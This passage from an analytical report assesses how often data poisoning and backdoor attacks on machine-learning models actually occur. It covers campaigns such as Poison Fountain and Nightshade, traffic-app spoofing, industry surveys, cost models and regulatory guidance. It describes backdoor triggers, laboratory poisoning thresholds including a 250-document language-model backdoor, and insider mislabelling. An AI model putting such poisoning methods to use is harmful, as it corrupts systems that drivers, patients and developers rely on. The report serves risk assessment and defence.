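The researchers can't tell from the finished dataset FineWeb whether the campaign has succeeded, because the version they searched includes web pages only up to June 2025, before the campaign began. They also didn't train a model on the faulty documents, so any effect on a model is unmeasured. Poison Fountain therefore meets the first condition and partly meets the second. TechRadar notes that AI companies filter and review their data long before it becomes part of a model.

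Artists have used a similar tool called Nightshade on a larger scale. It makes small changes to pictures that can corrupt what an image generator learns from them. People downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. According to work that Zhang and colleagues summarise, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for one prompt, but simple processing such as enlarging the images can weaken protections of this type. The number of downloads shows that many people are willing to try poisoning, but it is not evidence that they have damaged a commercial model.

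### False traffic jams

The closest physical parallel to these cases doesn't involve training data. In a video released in February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin. All the phones were using Google Maps, which showed a traffic jam on an almost empty street.

Navigation services estimate the speed of traffic from the movements of phones. If a service simply averaged them, 99 phones moving at 4 km/h and five cars driving at 40 km/h would give

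$$\frac{99\times 4 + 5\times 40}{104} \approx 5.7\text{ km/h}$$

The service would then estimate that driving down the street takes about seven times as long as it really does, and could direct drivers to another street. A real service probably uses a more careful calculation, but Weckert's phones evidently distorted its result too.

In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara showed that software could imitate large numbers of phones and report false traffic to Waze, a navigation app that relies on its users' reports. Such an attack could reroute real cars without anyone having to pull a cart of a hundred phones down the street.

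In both cases the false data describe the traffic at that moment. When the phones stop reporting, the jam disappears from the map, and the routing program is unchanged. The attack would become poisoning if the service stored the false speeds and later trained a model on them, for example to predict Monday traffic on the street. One afternoon with a handcart would probably have little effect on such a forecast, because data from other Mondays would outweigh it, but an attacker with imitation phones could repeat the attack every week.

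The possible harm is mostly indirect. A diverted driver loses time, and a false jam could delay an ambulance whose crew relied on the app. But the driver still controls the car and can see the road. A poisoned model that steers or brakes would leave much less time to correct its mistakes.

### What a lack of recorded injuries would show

These well-known cases are not a complete record of poisoning, so they don't show that it has never injured anyone. Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any of the analyst reports and surveys it checked. Even a thorough search of ATLAS, the news and the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm involving AI) would find only cases that somebody had recognised as poisoning. Reporters would probably describe a crash caused by an undiscovered backdoor as a software fault or a driver's mistake.

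How much an empty record would prove depends on how often people recognise such attacks. If $N$ harmful attacks had taken place, and each independently had a probability $d$ of being recognised and made public, the probability of an empty record would be

$$P(\text{empty}) = (1-d)^N$$

If each attack had a 50% chance of being recognized, five attacks would all go unrecorded only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 10%, all five would go unrecorded 59% of the time, and it would take 29 attacks to bring the chance of an empty record below 5%. If the chance were 1%, it would take about 300. An empty record would therefore be good evidence that there had not been many attacks, but poor evidence that there had not been a few.

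Nobody has measured $d$, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. An investigator would have to suspect the model, obtain the training data, find the poisoned examples and show that somebody had planted them. The company might then keep the finding to itself, as Microsoft did with the details of the attack on Tay.

The recorded attacks were also conspicuous in a way that a careful attack on a vehicle would not be. Tay's attackers worked in public, the spammers sent huge numbers of reports, and McAfee's researchers noticed the mutants on VirusTotal because there were suddenly so many of them. In the laboratory, 20 altered images were enough to mislead a lane detection model, and an employee of a labelling company who altered that many would cause no such surge.

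Other attacks would be easier to recognise. Terrorists, extortionists or protesters might claim responsibility. A backdoor that affected a whole fleet could cause several similar crashes, each with the same object in view, and investigators could compare the recordings. Attacks in the formula would then no longer be independent, because finding the cause of one crash could explain the others.

A lack of recorded injuries would also be weak evidence about future injuries if attackers have had few opportunities so far. If developers began to train machines heavier than tabletop arms on public data, the same attack could do much more damage than it could in the period the records cover.

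After a crash, an investigator with access to the model could remove the suspected trigger object from the camera recording and run the model on it again. If the error disappeared, the object had probably caused it, but the test wouldn't show whether an attacker had planted a backdoor or the model had learned a shortcut by accident. To find out, the investigator would need the original training data and a record of who had supplied each example. A manufacturer that had deleted either might never learn whether the crash was an attack.

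## What practitioners and official bodies say about the risk

Because practitioners can describe an incident without naming their employer, anonymous surveys can uncover attacks that never became public, though not attacks that nobody noticed.

### How companies ranked poisoning

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. At each, they asked a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security which attack on a list would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 choices, followed by model stealing (copying a model by querying it) with 6. Backdoored models got 4. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had only one choice, so at least one count is wrong.

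None of the organisations chose evasion attacks with physical objects, such as stickers on road signs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the organisations had no cars or drones. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about physical harm. One financial company was worried about inappropriate recommendations to customers and mentioned the attack on Tay. The researchers suspect that Tay's fame is partly why poisoning ranked first.

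Respondents were asked how much an attack would matter, not how likely it was. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing emails and malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

### Which attacks practitioners had met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and if so, how. Twenty-four said yes. Based on the descriptions, the researchers classified only five of these cases as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Most of the others were data breaches or ordinary hacking, or were described too vaguely to classify.

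One of the two poisoning reports came from a practitioner whose company relied on a partner's employees to label training data. These employees were stalling or sabotaging the work because they feared losing their jobs to automation, and this harmed the models. Deliberately mislabelling data would count as poisoning, though stalling would not. Several driving experiments assume an attacker at a labelling company, and this is a rare report of such people. However, it is a single unverified sentence and describes general damage to the models, not a backdoor. The other poisoning report mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs".

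In two of the evasion reports, image-recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. The practitioners who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Two reports from 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the sample were random, so few cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. The question also had no time limit, so 1.4% isn't a yearly rate.

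About 17% of the practitioners thought an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months was likely, and half thought it unlikely. Those who dismissed poisoning most often argued that outsiders couldn't reach their training data (14 replies). Others said poisoning didn't fit their application (9) or doubted that anyone would want to try it (8). One respondent's company collected all its data in its own clinical studies, which is a good defence against outsiders but wouldn't have stopped the disgruntled labellers.

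The researchers also included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so ratings like these partly reflect how alarming a description sounds.

### Why newer surveys report far more attacks

In a much larger survey, 26% of 3,000 IT security leaders said their organisations had suffered data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that the polling company Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a security compliance platform.

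That is more than 18 times the rate in the 2022 survey. Poisoning may have become more common, but the difference in method could explain much of the gap. When Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only 2 of the 24 people who had reported an incident described poisoning. A security manager might also count malware in a downloaded model as poisoning, as Vectra AI did. A company that sells compliance software also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number.

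Suppose that a share $a$ of organisations has been attacked, that a share $d$ of those notice and report it, and that a share $f$ of the others report an attack that never happened. The survey result is then

$$r = ad + (1-a)f$$

A survey would get a result of 26% if nobody had been attacked and 26% mistakenly believed they had, or if 52% had been attacked, half of those had noticed, and nobody was mistaken. The 1.4% result is compatible with 14% having been attacked, if only one in ten noticed. Neither survey measured the rate at which victims notice attacks ($d$) or the rate of mistaken reports ($f$), so neither can show how often poisoning occurs.

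In a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, 34% of respondents named risks to model integrity, such as poisoning, among their top concerns about AI, while 61% named the exposure of sensitive data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so its results may be older than the publication date suggests. Those with a security education were more likely to worry about attacks on models, but a machine learning education had no clear link to that worry. One of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised data poisoning.

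*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts 29 problem reports from developers about data integrity in AI projects. Some describe training data contaminated with harmful content. Others identify only a weakness, such as possible tampering when a project runs on untrusted computers, so the total is not a count of attacks.

### How much training data outsiders can reach

In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) returned to the argument that outsiders can't reach the training data. They questioned 271 practitioners, about 9% of them in the car industry and 15% in healthcare. Only 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data, and 4.7% allowed access to both the training data and the model's input, which a backdoor attack requires. Access to the input is much easier to get with cars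 and robots, because anyone can put an object in front of a camera on a public street.

Outsiders can also poison data at its source. At least 42% of the practitioners who kept their training data closed took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from such sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, so they could inherit a backdoor without using any poisoned data.

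The researchers compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. In an earlier review, 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers described attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents took that share of their training data from public sources, and most took either much more or none. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than is realistic.

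That criticism is fair for attacks that degrade a whole model, but weaker for backdoors. A company that takes 1% of a million training examples from public sources exposes 10,000 examples to tampering, far more than many laboratory backdoors needed. But an attacker would rarely control everything in a public source, so the share of public data overstates what any one person could alter.

### Whether attackers would bother

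Sceptics argue that attackers have easier means. The best-known version of this argument is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's error, and many laboratory attacks use it to find the most damaging change. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who worked this way, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that real attackers have no access to the internals of a deployed intrusion detector, and that crude changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

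Both papers are about evading software that detects intruders in computer networks. Their argument also applies to poisoned data that an attacker has to calculate, such as the false sensor readings for the water plants or the false warfarin records. It doesn't apply to the simplest backdoors, because an attacker can put a yellow note on a stop sign and label the image "speed limit" without calculating a gradient.

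Carlini ended a talk on poisoning web datasets by calling such attacks "a practical threat". He had told his audience that anyone who had downloaded certain datasets in the previous six months had trusted him not to poison them. Sceptics can also cite the talk's opening remark that, despite about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, "there are almost no 'real' attacks". But he was blaming researchers for studying the potential impact of attacks rather than whether they were possible, so the remark is poor support for the view that poisoning is nothing to worry about.

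The case for early action is that poisoning can cost little, lie dormant for a long time and affect many machines that share a model. Hershkovitz (2026) makes all three points in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). He argues that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up, and that a dormant backdoor could be in place long before a crisis.

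The number of machines is probably the crux, because it decides whether poisoning is worth the trouble. Suppose a poisoning attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, while hacking a single machine costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. Poisoning is then cheaper per affected machine if the number of machines $N$ that share the model satisfies

$$N > \frac{C/p}{c/q}$$

In an invented example, a poisoning attempt costs $50,000 and succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs $5 million on average. Hacking one machine costs $1,000 and works half the time, so each hacked machine costs $2,000. Poisoning is then cheaper if one success affects more than 2,500 machines. So the sceptics are probably right about an attacker who wants to sabotage one robot, but their case is much less clear for a fleet. An attacker targeting a fleet could also try to break into the manufacturer's software-update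 system, which might be easier than poisoning or hacking machines one by one. A backdoor with a physical trigger also requires someone to show the trigger to each machine, unless it occurs by chance.

Leaving an attack dormant until a crisis is risky for the attacker, because the manufacturer may retrain or replace the model first. Dormancy matters more as a reason to keep good records now, since a developer who starts recording the origin of training data after the first attack can't reliably reconstruct who supplied the examples already in use.

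### What NIST, CISA and the INSS memorandum conclude

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats poisoning as an established class of attack but describes it as difficult to carry out in the real world. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators shared definitions, which don't require an estimate of how often attacks occur.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its local and international partners issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the guidance recommends steps against poisoning to federal agencies, owners of critical infrastructure and private companies, such as verifying where data come from and checking their quality. Agencies can reasonably recommend such steps before anyone has been hurt, particularly when they also catch accidental errors. The guidance therefore shows that officials consider the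 threat plausible, but it isn't evidence that attacks are common.

Hershkovitz goes further and writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His memorandum, published in April 2026 with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, presents four "prominent real-world" cases. Only one of them, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, probably involved a deployed model that learned from poisoned data.

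Two of the memorandum's four cases are research demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues edited no Wikipedia articles and gave nobody a false image, although the memorandum's summary refers to "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION". The memorandum correctly labels the fourth case, the warfarin experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, as research in its detailed account. The dose changes it quotes come from a test in which a fifth of the training records were false, and the attack did not target particular patients. The summary nevertheless attributes the danger to "small, targeted changes".

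In the remaining case, the Pravda network, Hershkovitz reports that investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. This is good evidence that its material reached a source that developers use for training. He also claims that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but his evidence for an effect on models is that chatbots gave no warnings about Pravda content, which doesn't show that they had learned anything from it.

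The memorandum also states that criminals now offer "data poisoning-as-a-service". The footnote to this claim cites academic papers on attack methods, a company blog, a web article on the supposed business model and a forecast for 2025, but no criminal case.

These problems weaken the claim that poisoning is already widespread. They matter less for the advice, because a government could follow it even if it thought attacks were rare. The advice is to trace data from the start, test how analysts behave when a model's output is plausible but wrong, and plan for some poisoning to succeed.

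### Military systems

Hershkovitz lists targeting and surveillance among the military functions that poisoning could affect. ExecutiveGov, citing the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, says an adversary could change how its vehicles look in the images used to train a system that identifies targets.

The access problem is smaller here than in most cases. An army decides how its vehicles look to foreign satellites and drones, so it can influence the training data without breaking into a computer. It still can't control which images the other side selects or how analysts label them. If the system later missed a vehicle or mistook a civilian lorry for a tank, people could die, unless whoever approved the strike noticed the error. But the example is hypothetical, and the article that reports it also promotes a conference panel on the subject.

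The same article overstates a finding by Souly and colleagues. It says that attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to create a backdoor in a language model of any size, but the researchers put the documents directly into the training data and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning. Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks that exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or of ready-made components used in training. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. A company that trains only on its own measurements could argue that it needs few defenses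 against outsiders, but that argument would be much harder to make for a company that downloads recordings from strangers.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars mainly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, and a duty to protect the data used to train a car's systems would have to come from those rules.
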